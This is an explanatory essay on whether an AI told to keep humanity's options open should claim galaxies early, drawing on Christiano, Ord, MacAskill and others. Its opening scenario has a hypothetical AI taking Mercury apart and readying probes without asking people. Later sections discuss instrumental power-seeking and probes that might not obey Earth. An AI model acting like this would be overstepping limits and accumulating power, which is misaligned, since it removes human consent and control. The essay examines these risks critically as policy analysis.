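# Whether keeping humanity's long-term options open means claiming cosmic resources early

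## The question and the background it needs

An option-preserving mandate is an instruction to a powerful AI to keep open the range of futures that humanity could later choose. The idea is part of the debate over what people should ask of AI systems far more capable than today's. Some of those futures need a great deal of room, and the supply of cosmic resources (matter and usable energy beyond Earth, from the solar system to distant galaxies) slowly shrinks. So although the instruction sounds cautious, an AI following it might conclude that caution means taking as much of the universe as it can reach, soon, and keeping it until people decide what they want.

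Suppose a group of governments gives such an AI the mandate and nothing more specific. The AI goes through the futures people might one day want. Some need only Earth, others need the Milky Way, and a few need every galaxy a ship could reach. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the value lost while cosmic resources go unused "astronomical waste". The expansion of space also carries galaxies out of range. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about three a year are lost this way. Another civilization, or a breakaway group of humans, might reach the rest first. People have never said whether they want these galaxies, and each year of waiting leaves fewer to offer them. So the AI borrows a plan from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). It starts to take Mercury apart for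 solar collectors and prepares to send a probe to every galaxy in range.

### The inference in five steps

Claiming, in what follows, means gaining exclusive control of resources, whether or not anyone uses them. The holder is whoever physically controls them on humanity's behalf: an AI, a state or a company. The AI in the example reasons like this:

1. More resources allow more possible futures. The test of this step is what counts as an option.
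2. Unclaimed resources shrink with time or go to others. The tests are how much each year of delay costs, and whether any rival exists.
3. A holder can keep claimed resources unused. The test is how much power early expansion would put in one place, since a holder that can shut everyone else out of a galaxy is powerful even if it leaves the galaxy alone.
4. The holder will hand the resources over when humanity asks. The test is whether distant machines would still obey people on Earth.
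5. So the mandate requires claiming early. The test is how early claiming compares with waiting, and with agreeing on rules first.

The first four steps don't quite establish the fifth, which also requires that claiming closes off less than it keeps open. Some people may want a universe that humanity left alone, or one in which no single party ever held such a lead over the rest, and a launch towards every galaxy in range would immediately damage both of those futures. Claiming early also needs its own defence, because if a delay made the probes faster or the holder more trustworthy, claiming later could preserve more than claiming now.

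### Why anyone would give such an instruction

The mandate to keep options open is attractive because people do not know what they want in the long run, and do not agree about it. An AI with this mandate would leave the question to its makers and give them time to answer it, instead of settling it for them by pursuing a definite goal for the far future. Some writers hope for a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it values before taking steps it cannot undo.

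People may not have enough time to deliberate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI able to do the work of human researchers would fit about a century of technological progress into a decade. Human brains and institutions would not speed up to match, so people would face hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they could think them through. A standing instruction to protect humanity's long-term options looks sensible in those conditions.

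Protecting a choice can take resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) uses "flexible influence" to mean resources and power that their owner can later use for whatever goal they settle on. In the comments, he gave "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as an example of the kind of request he had in mind. This is close to the option-preserving mandate, with one user in place of humanity.

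The replies to Christiano raised a difficulty that also applies to claiming galaxies. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, saw a tension between wanting such an AI to respect people's present wishes, mistakes included, and wanting it to do as well in the long run as an AI that ignores those mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant the wishes people would have on reflection. A user might not know which resources will help and still want the AI to gather them. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that people may now dislike what they would approve of on reflection. Christiano replied that he would still prefer an AI that served his actual preferences to any other kind, though he granted that any particular process of reflection might fail to capture them.

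This matters in practice for the AI in the example, which could prepare the launch on behalf of people who would say no if it asked them that week. The phrase "keep our options open" doesn't specify whether it has to ask them.

### Occupying, reserving and using up

People can mean three different acts by "claiming" a galaxy, and the inference works for only one of them.

The first way to claim a place is to occupy it with machines. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that a civilization could station across the universe even if it did not want to use any of it. These probes "could remain unobtrusively present to prevent unauthorized changes". They would leave the stars and planets much as they were while keeping anyone else from taking them.

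Parties can reserve cosmic resources without launching anything, by agreeing in advance who may own or manage which resources, or that nobody may. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab offworld resources among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, and recommends early work on a legal framework for property claims on those resources. People can amend a rule much more easily than they can redirect probes halfway to another galaxy. But a rule restrains only parties who accept it or whom others can compel, and it can't stop the expansion of space from putting resources out of reach.

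Using up resources means turning matter and energy into something else, such as habitats or computation. Later generations can't decide what to do with energy that has already been used, so a holder that uses up a galaxy makes that decision for them.

The five steps require occupation. Reserving a galaxy by rule does not keep it in range, so it answers only part of step 2, and using the galaxy up contradicts step 3. In practice, though, occupying a galaxy involves using some of it. The plan in *Eternity in six hours* consumes Mercury before the first probe leaves, and each probe that arrives would take planets apart to build more collectors and launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the collectors would need less than 0.1% of the solar system's planetary mass, but later generations could no longer choose to keep Mercury. Occupation also leaves the stars burning, and stopping that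 loss would require harvesting or altering them, which is a form of use.

### Self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at each destination and sends them on, so the sender only has to make the first launch. Nobody has built one, so Armstrong and Sandberg ask what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build, a method they call exploratory engineering.

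Their scheme starts with machines on Mercury, which mine material for solar collectors and put the collectors into orbit around the Sun. The energy the collectors send back powers more mining, so the process grows exponentially. Under the scheme's assumptions, the machines use up Mercury in about 31 years, removing most of it in the last four. Fixed launchers then throw the probes outwards, so that no probe has to carry fuel for its own acceleration. Each probe coasts, inert, for millions or billions of years. On arrival it brakes with a rocket, settles on a planet or asteroid, gathers starlight and builds copies, which go on to the other stars of that galaxy. Because the probes fly straight to their targets rather than hopping from star to star, two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach nearly every star within range.

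How far they get depends on speed, and speed depends on how the probe brakes. These are the figures for a self-copying payload of 30 grams:

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies in range | Launch cost, as time of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 35 tonnes | 4 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
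| 80% | fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The 30-gram payload is a guess, and the energy required depends heavily on it. Armstrong and Sandberg base the figure on a comparison with seeds (a small acorn weighs a gram and grows into an oak). Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a conservative 1980 design. Payloads that large would require between 900 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, instead of the hours and minutes in the last column, which is still brief on a galactic timescale. They think their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies, because hitting a speck of dust at such speeds can destroy a probe. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the small group of galaxies that includes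 the Milky Way.

Other civilizations could use the same method, so probes also matter to the question of rivals. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes astronomer David Kipping's deliberately simple model of how probes spread. Its three main quantities are the rate at which galaxies without probes become galaxies with them, the probes' speed, and when in cosmic history the first probes appear.

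### The reachable universe

The space between distant galaxies is stretching, which carries them apart like marks on a rubber band. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity is strong enough to hold small groups of galaxies together, so the Milky Way will keep its 54 companions in the Local Group but lose all other galaxies. Because the stretching is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

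Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years today. Cosmologists call the boundary the event horizon. It lies well inside the part of the universe that telescopes can see, because the light now arriving from beyond it set out long ago, when the gap was smaller. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Some galaxies that recede faster than light are still inside the horizon, though people often assume that such galaxies are out of reach.

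The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a ship leaving now could ever reach, so the event horizon is its outer bound. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars within that bound. The Milky Way has roughly 250 billion stars, at most a few ten-billionths of the total. Real ships would be slower than light, and one that kept up a tenth of light speed would get only a tenth as far and could reach only a thousandth of the volume. The most optimistic row of the table has only 4.1 billion galaxies, partly because its probes coast and lose speed as space expands, and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

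A probe travelling at light speed could return, or send a report home, only from galaxies within about 8.2 billion light years. Ord estimates that this smaller sphere holds around 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of those a probe could reach. Probes could settle the rest, but no message sent from there would ever reach Earth.

In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be within reach. These figures assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough, the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear, and so would one of the two reasons in step 2.

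### Where the steps come from

The full argument combines ideas from several literatures, and few authors endorse it in this bare form. The idea that parts of the universe are moving out of humanity's reach comes from cosmology and from philosophers who write about the long-term future, some of whom reject the conclusion that humanity should hurry. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, considers "a grand strategy of haste" and rejects it because the share of the universe that humanity loses each year is so small. The idea of gathering influence for an owner who has not yet decided how to use it comes from Christiano, but his post is about competition with AI systems whose goals differ from their users' and does not propose a plan for settling galaxies.

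Armstrong and Sandberg come closest to the whole chain in a passage on why a civilization would expand at all. They suggest that each civilization might be happy to leave the universe empty, yet fear that another will seize resources and use them against it. Since all of them can reason this way, "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first". They offer this as a reason to expect aliens to have spread, not as advice to humanity. This expectation is part of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of aliens. The civilizations in the passage also act for themselves and never have to hand over what they take, so the argument doesn't support step 4.

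## The case for claiming early and deciding later

Christiano supplies the hand-over that Armstrong and Sandberg's argument lacks. He wants people to be able to take their time deciding what they value without falling behind others. His proposal is the best starting point for defending claiming resources early.

### Competing through AI while people deliberate

Christiano separates deliberation from competition. Deliberation is thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking to other people and settling disagreements. Competition is making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Both change the people who take part. Competition rewards people who can win a fight, who delegate to whichever AI is available first and who adopt whatever ideas spread best. People who deliberate can instead become who they want to be, and can wait to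 trust an AI until its judgment is better than their own. Christiano expects competition to speed up over the next hundred years as AI systems take it over, and fears it will derail deliberation.

In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, disagree about what they want. They could agree to stop fighting while they work it out, but the pause would have to cover economic growth as well as weapons, because any growth could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano doesn't dismiss such a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and far enough off that people probably need a stopgap.

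His stopgap is to "decouple" the two activities. Alice and Bob keep competing, but they prevent the competition from affecting the conclusions they reach. Without AI they could do this only in part, since years of struggle would change them both. With AI systems that reliably act for them, they could leave the AIs to earn money, fight any wars and keep them safe while they talked. Once they knew better what they wanted, they would tell the AIs how to use whatever the AIs had gathered. Eventually their personal efforts would matter so little to the competition that they could ignore it.

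The example also applies to space. Suppose Alice's country wants to fill distant galaxies with people and Bob's wants to leave them dark. If their AIs claim what they can now, the two countries can spend a century discussing what to do with the galaxies, which will still be available when they finish. Neither country has to win the argument before the galaxies recede out of reach or the other side launches.

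This works only if the AIs stay loyal to their owners and can protect them from the harms of the competition. If the most competitive systems have aims of their own, Alice can keep up only by empowering an AI that will eventually compete with her. Christiano also doubts that anyone can fully separate persuasion from deliberation. Alice and Bob have to talk to learn from each other, and talking gives each a chance to manipulate the other. They could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but either might become hostile before they met again.

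### Copying a rival's strategy

Delegation serves Alice well only if her AI, which doesn't yet know what she will want, can keep up with an AI that has a definite goal. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

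The name comes from game theory. In symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible. The AI version is about shares of resources. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people can split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and each coalition can do whatever the AI does. Each should then expect to do as well as the AI, so together they should keep about 99%.

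Space looks like a favourable case for the assumption. Solar collectors, launchers and probes are useful whether the sender plans to fill a galaxy or leave it alone, so an AI without a final goal could launch as early as an AI with one.

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire matter and energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. Preserving options seems to fit this pattern. Let F(R) be the set of futures that humanity could bring about with resources R. If people are free to leave part of what they hold unused, a larger amount R′ keeps open every future they could reach with R and may add others, so F(R) ⊆ F(R′) whenever R ≤ R′.

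Claiming resources early closes off futures that depend on how people came by their resources, such as one in which no one ever took over the universe. Omohundro and Bostrom also had reason to offer their argument as a warning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. If the same opening moves serve nearly every objective, such a system will launch the same probes whether it plans to hand the galaxies over or keep them, and people watching the launch couldn't tell which kind they had built.

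Critics have also questioned whether strategies are so easy to copy. One commenter pointed out that an unaligned AI plans towards its goal rather than towards influence, so an AI with no final goal can't simply run the same planning process. Christiano answered that good plans for a lasting effect can be translated into plans for flexible influence, and that this is what the assumption claims. Wei Dai thought the assumption made more sense as a goal for researchers to work towards than as a fact to rely on. He added that even then it would help only if flexible influence later got people what they really want.

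Impatience is a further problem, because many people care more about the next few decades than about the next billion years, while an unaligned AI might devote everything it has to the far future. Christiano approximated by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. The AI then gets a one-time advantage, after which the competition goes on as before. Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. His objection is especially serious for galaxies. If whoever arrives first can hold a galaxy indefinitely, coalitions that were slow to start have no later chance to catch up.

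### What Christiano expects before anyone launches

In the discussion of decoupling, Christiano expected a much less hurried future, with strong global coordination before space colonization. He guessed that each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the value at stake. Once technology has advanced about as far as it can, he thought, minds running on computers could deliberate perhaps a million times faster than biological humans, while colonization would take decades to millennia. Such minds could reach clear agreements about space before any ship left the solar system, so they wouldn't need to claim resources before deliberating.

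Biological humans are much slower. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that ships fast enough to matter could leave long before ordinary people had decided. He had imagined giving biological humans ten years or more, perhaps as much as a generation, but conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he held with little confidence, was that faster minds would first agree on terms that protected slower people, and that many people would then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share.

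He did see one early reason for speed. Under a rule that the first to arrive owns what they find, parties would race for the nearest stars. But he expects people to drop that rule before they colonize anything. If he is right, much of the pressure to claim early comes from a property rule that people could change, and the rest comes from physics.

Christiano also worries about the people whose claims the AIs would protect. At present, people who use their resources badly tend to lose them to others, and he finds it scary to give up that check. He imagines three people who might misuse their share. Alice never gets round to thinking about what she wants. Bob belongs to a community that reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. Charlie is careless, and given enough time he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. All three would gradually lose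 influence under competition, but under ideal decoupling each keeps a full share however long the mistake lasts, and everyone else can only wait for them to correct it.

This becomes a strong objection to early claiming when galaxies are at stake, because an AI that faithfully guards a billion galaxies for Bob's community will also carry out any insane conclusions the community reaches. Christiano still favours decoupling on balance. He suggests that people could go on competing in ways that do little harm, such as over which state is the best place to live. They might also accept temporary restrictions until they had shown reasonable competence. But someone would have to judge when they had done so, and that person would have great influence over a deliberation that was supposed to be free of such pressure.

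### Insurance against losing everything

A civilization on one planet can lose all its options in a single catastrophe, which gives a cautious AI another reason to spread out. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) lays out the reasoning. A catastrophe can end civilization only if it reaches every pocket of humanity, which is far less likely if a disaster in one pocket doesn't bring disaster to the others. Settling space would separate the pockets in this way and greatly reduce the danger. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that every civilization must become spacefaring to survive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting a colony on Mars.

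The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), doubts that settlement would help enough, or soon enough. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1%, nearly a thousand. Settlement would therefore be very valuable as insurance if it could push the risk in each century close to zero.

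Thorstad grants that settlement would greatly reduce natural risks, since an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But these risks are already small. He cites Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is one in ten thousand from natural risks and one in six from all risks together. If both figures held for every later century and every such catastrophe meant extinction, the future would be worth five centuries by Thorstad's formula. Removing the natural risks completely through settlement would add about four months.

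Ord and others attribute much of the remaining risk to engineered diseases and to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that settlements light years apart might have years of warning before a disaster reached them. Thorstad accepts this for very distant descendants, but humanity would need many millennia to spread that far. In his model, the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably not survive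 to reach the safe period.

Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that Thorstad gives up on settlement too quickly. Long distances would make wars between planets slow and mostly pointless, and would give defenders time to prepare. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology could travel as a signal, but someone would have to receive it. Some settlers would leave to get away from the rest of humanity and would refuse all contact. Rendall's argument requires only a minority of settlements to last, because even those could give humanity a very long future.

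One reader replied that a hostile AI wouldn't need a receiver, since it could send automated killer probes far more easily than humans could send a colony. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so hiding elsewhere in the solar system might not help much. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that attackers would be at a disadvantage over such distances. The reader answered that an AI that wanted every available resource would have a motive. Neither had much evidence about what such an AI would want, because none exists.

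Spreading out may also create dangers. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* accepts that settlement protects against nuclear war, eruptions and asteroids, which stay local. Other hazards could spread from star to star, including runaway self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything as it expanded. Each of perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent settlements would be another place where such a disaster could start. The post concludes that without extremely effective government across the galaxy, some settlement would almost inevitably start one. That conclusion is too confident, given that no one knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered at all, but the argument weakens the idea that more settlements always mean more safety. *Security among the stars* argues more modestly that settlers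 would have to design their colonies to stop local disasters from spreading, which would make the colonies less economically viable.

Thorstad's case is stronger for the next few centuries, and Rendall's is plausible for the distant future. But Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single system able to manage the risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to him, argues that such a system, if benign, might permanently neutralize the other threats. The omission matters a lot here because an AI able to take Mercury apart might also be able to stop an engineered plague. Humanity's survival would then depend much more on how the AI behaved on Earth than on how many planets humans had settled.

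Even if settlement provides insurance, the argument doesn't justify claiming every galaxy in range. A modest number of self-sufficient colonies would provide most of the protection, and they would need people, or at least the means to create them. Gottlieb notes that the argument doesn't require humanity to begin now, and that waiting might make the job easier and cheaper. The insurance argument is also in tension with the mandate, because settlements provide the best insurance when they are independent of Earth, and the mandate needs holdings that follow decisions made there. Rendall's hermits, for example, are safe because they ignore all messages from outside, so they would also ignore a request to give up their planet.

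### Whether a claim can be released

The asymmetry argument is the simplest reason to claim early. People don't know whether they will want a distant galaxy, so a cautious AI should compare the mistakes it could make:

| | People later want the galaxy | People later don't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI claimed it early | They use it | They release it |
| The AI left it alone | They can't have it, if it has moved out of range or gone to someone else | They lose nothing |

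Only the lower-left cell contains a permanent loss. If the AI claims a galaxy that people turn out not to want, they can give it up, but they cannot recover a galaxy that has receded too far. The AI should therefore claim galaxies before asking people whether they want them.

The weak point is the upper-right cell, where releasing the galaxy is supposed to restore it to its earlier state. In everyday cases, this kind of reasoning usually favours leaving things alone. A town that can't decide whether to drain a marsh leaves it, because it can always drain the marsh later but may never get it back. Claiming a galaxy is like draining the marsh in one respect, because an order to withdraw wouldn't rebuild the planets that the probes had taken apart, so releasing the galaxy wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted it untouched.

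Stopping the machines could be difficult as well. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* warns that expansion may become self-propagating once it reaches other stars. One successful probe is enough to settle a galaxy, so an order to release the galaxy would have to stop every self-replicating probe in it. Any probe that missed or failed to follow the order could settle the whole galaxy again.

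If people live in a claimed region, releasing it becomes a political matter. Gottlieb expects the first colonies to be extensions of nations on Earth, but he sees a greater risk of their values drifting from Earth's the farther away they are. Using Kevin Kohler's estimate of how far a government can reach, which draws on the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires, he puts the limit of governable space at about six light months. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away. A holder could avoid the problem by sending only machines, but galaxies without people in them would provide no insurance.

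Rivals also make it hard to give up a claim later. If the AI took a galaxy because a rival might have taken it, that is an equally good reason never to release it, since the rival could take it then. The AI could safely give the galaxy up only if it had no rivals, and in that case the only reason to hurry would be that galaxies are receding out of reach and stars are burning their fuel.

Christiano's own example includes another loss that releasing the resources can't undo. When Alice and Bob begin to talk, neither knows who will end up more powerful, so each has a reason to agree that the winner will treat the loser with respect. If their AIs race ahead, the result may be clear before they have agreed on anything, and they would then have permanently lost the chance to bargain as equals. The winner could still hand back half of the galaxies, but only as a gift, and the loser would depend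 on the winner's continued goodwill. Christiano suggests some workarounds, such as a quick agreement that both will avoid learning who won until they have settled on something better, but he admits he has no real solution.

Both choices can lead to permanent losses, so the AI has to compare their sizes. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, people who deliberated for thirty years before launching anything would lose about 90. If the AI instead claimed all 20 billion reachable galaxies at once, with a one-in-a-million chance that people could never make it release them, the expected loss would be 20,000 galaxies, over two hundred times as many. Claiming early would have the smaller expected loss only if the chance of a failed release were below about one in 200 million. Probes launched after people had decided would carry final orders from the start, so they wouldn't need to release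 anything. The estimate for waiting counts only galaxies that recede out of reach. If a rival could take a large part of the reachable universe during those thirty years, the expected loss from waiting would be far larger, which could reverse the result.

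## The case for waiting, and the case for staying put

Wanting to keep options open can also be a reason not to claim cosmic resources early. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends delaying space settlement for this reason in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Other writers think humanity should stay near home for as long as it can.

Many warnings about expanding into space concern inhabited colonies, which have their own people, laws and ambitions. An AI with a mandate to preserve humanity's options could try to answer these warnings by sending only placeholder probes, which would occupy a place, keep others out and otherwise do nothing until they received orders.

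### Delay as a way of keeping options open

MacAskill wants to postpone events that could force civilization onto one path, and he counts space settlement among them for two reasons. First, a country or company with a brief technological lead could take unowned resources within the solar system and outgrow everyone else without a fight, since the Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first division of them could last a very long time.

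Both reasons apply to placeholder probes. MacAskill's concern is who ends up owning the galaxies, whether or not anyone lives in them. If an AI working for one alliance sends placeholders to every galaxy in range, other countries can share those galaxies only if the alliance lets them. An AI that answered to all of humanity would be less worrying, but somebody would still have to run the solar collectors around the Sun, and whoever did would have the lead that MacAskill fears.

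He suggests several kinds of restriction. Governments could ban owning or using certain types or amounts of space resources, or require many countries to approve each claim. They could also rely on shared norms or non-binding agreements such as the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration. A restriction could cover objects in orbit, the rest of the solar system, or only what lies beyond it.

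The restrictions could be conditional or temporary. Some might take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI) or the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. Others might lapse after 20 years, for instance, or after a set amount of computation, unless governments renewed them. Thomas Jefferson argued similarly in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill's modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He thinks the temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States.

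MacAskill's most specific proposal is a clause that negotiators could add to any new space law. It would require international agreement before anyone could travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Alternatively, it could allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance. He also complains that the relevant governments and companies don't seriously discuss how to govern large-scale expansion, presumably because they think it very unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

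MacAskill says nobody has yet examined these ideas in depth, and he expects many of the suggestions in his essay to be misguided. An obvious weakness of an expiring ban is that whoever has prepared best can launch on the day it ends. Still, it serves the aim of keeping options open better than a permanent ban, under which every galaxy outside the Local Group would eventually become unreachable.

### Reflecting before expanding

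Delay would also give people time for the long reflection. In *The precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, a condition he calls existential security. They then reflect on what they want, and only afterwards try to achieve it.

Estimates of how long the long reflection would take vary enormously. Ord has suggested centuries or more, Wei Dai thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, gives "whether to attempt spreading to the stars" as an example of a decision that might have to wait (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, waiting even a million years would lose humanity only about 0.015% of those now within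 reach.

The essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), whose author also works at Forethought, draws its case for waiting from the moral record of earlier societies. If people had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation with them, and today they might take factory farming. Past societies also believed they had avoided serious moral error, so people today have little reason to trust the same belief about themselves.

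Errors in moral theory could do just as much harm. The essay compares two views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If the threshold is 1 and a galaxy contains a trillion people who each have a welfare of 0.5, the galaxy's value is plus half a trillion under totalism and minus half a trillion under the critical-level view. If the critical-level view were correct, a civilization that filled the universe with such people because it believed totalism would have caused a disaster.

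The essay's author thinks AI could shorten the reflection, perhaps making more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. One reader preferred to reflect and expand at the same time, because they doubted that AI systems could do the necessary creative thinking and feared that humanity might die out while it waited. They also argued that long chains of reasoning, including moral ones, go wrong unless people test them against the world.

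An AI that launches placeholders while people deliberate would be doing something close to that. The argument about slavery doesn't obviously count against it, since a probe that does nothing can't carry slavery anywhere. But the probe's designers have to specify whose orders it obeys. Suppose a European empire had sent out placeholders in 1750 with instructions to hold the stars until humanity decided what to do with them. The people who wrote those instructions would have had to define "humanity", and they would probably have left out the people they enslaved. The placeholders would then have spread that moral error to the stars even without colonists. Designers today would face similar questions about whether animals, future generations or AI systems should have a say. Waiting would at least let them correct their answers before any probe left the solar system.

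### Who would enforce the wait

The economist Robin Hanson opposes the long reflection. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he points out that people constantly make changes they cannot practically undo. Many small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to a change so broad that reversing it would take enormous resources. To prevent this for centuries, some authority would have to control ordinary choices all over the world. That would be far more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such an authority should be called a "world government".

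He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People used to a static society devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it indefinitely, and humanity would lose the options that the reflection was supposed to protect.

Felix Stocker raised a related difficulty in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it reflects. But eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would be the sort of momentous decision that people were supposed to leave for the reflection. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* describes the more general objection that reducing risk and keeping options open are in conflict throughout, so humanity can't finish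 one before starting the other. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds the worry that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

Ord anticipated part of this criticism. He warns that turning the world into one country could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He prefers the fewest binding rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

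Readers debated Hanson's objection in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One argued that a long reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answered that this line is hard to draw, because with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Other readers noted that most of human history was static by modern standards, so people might adapt to a static society better than Hanson expects. Some agreed that a long reflection would be grim but preferred it to the alternatives they feared, such as destruction by AI.

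Hanson's objection is much weaker against a delay that covers only space. He accepts that people might slow change in a few narrow areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. MacAskill's proposal fits within that concession. A ban on interstellar launches would leave people free to trade, invent things and change their societies, and nobody would have to supervise these activities.

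Such a ban would still have to bind everyone able to launch, since one successful probe is enough to settle a galaxy. Preparations for a fast launch would be hard to hide from inspectors because the launch would take so much energy. At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probe would have a kinetic energy of about 5 × 10^20 joules, close to what the whole world now uses in a year. MacAskill argues more generally that regulators have more ways to slow rapid industrial growth than they have with software, because industrial growth takes time and visibly changes the physical world. Countries that can see what their rivals are building also have more reason to keep a mutual promise.

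Slow probes need far less energy than fast ones, so inspectors might miss them. But in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone expects that faster ships sent later could catch up with an early, slow mission. A ban that stopped only fast launches would therefore still be useful.

The fear of concentrated power also counts against claiming resources early. An AI that occupied every galaxy in range and kept all rivals out would have far more power over humanity's future than a team of inspectors watching for launches.

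### Wars between distant colonies

Some critics think settlement itself is the danger, however long people deliberate first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space makes the destruction of humanity more likely, partly because of weapons. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes his warning that giant lasers and energy beams might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles strike across the Earth. He thinks the distances farther out are too great for such sudden attacks.

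Sending only placeholders would not avoid this danger, because it begins in our own solar system. A launcher that can send a 35-tonne probe out at half the speed of light could also fire one at Earth. From Mercury's orbit, the probe would arrive within half an hour, with far more energy than all the world's nuclear weapons combined. Other governments would have to trust whoever controlled the launchers, even if the probes were harmless once they reached another galaxy.

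The writer Phil Torres was inspired by Deudney's book but is more concerned with the distant future. In Nautilus (2018), Torres predicts that settlers on different planets would adapt to different conditions and alter their bodies and minds, until they became separate species with separate cultures. They would struggle to understand one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each group would distrust the others and arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would see the weapons as preparation for an attack and arm themselves too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

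On Earth, governments and deterrence help prevent such wars, but Torres doubts that either would work between stars. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light years away, so a government on Earth would learn of a war there about 20 years late. A peacekeeping force travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 years to arrive. Deterrence works only if victims can identify their attacker, which would be hard if there were billions of species. They must also be able to strike back, which a powerful enough first attack might prevent. Without effective government or deterrence, even a peaceful civilization might decide to attack first.

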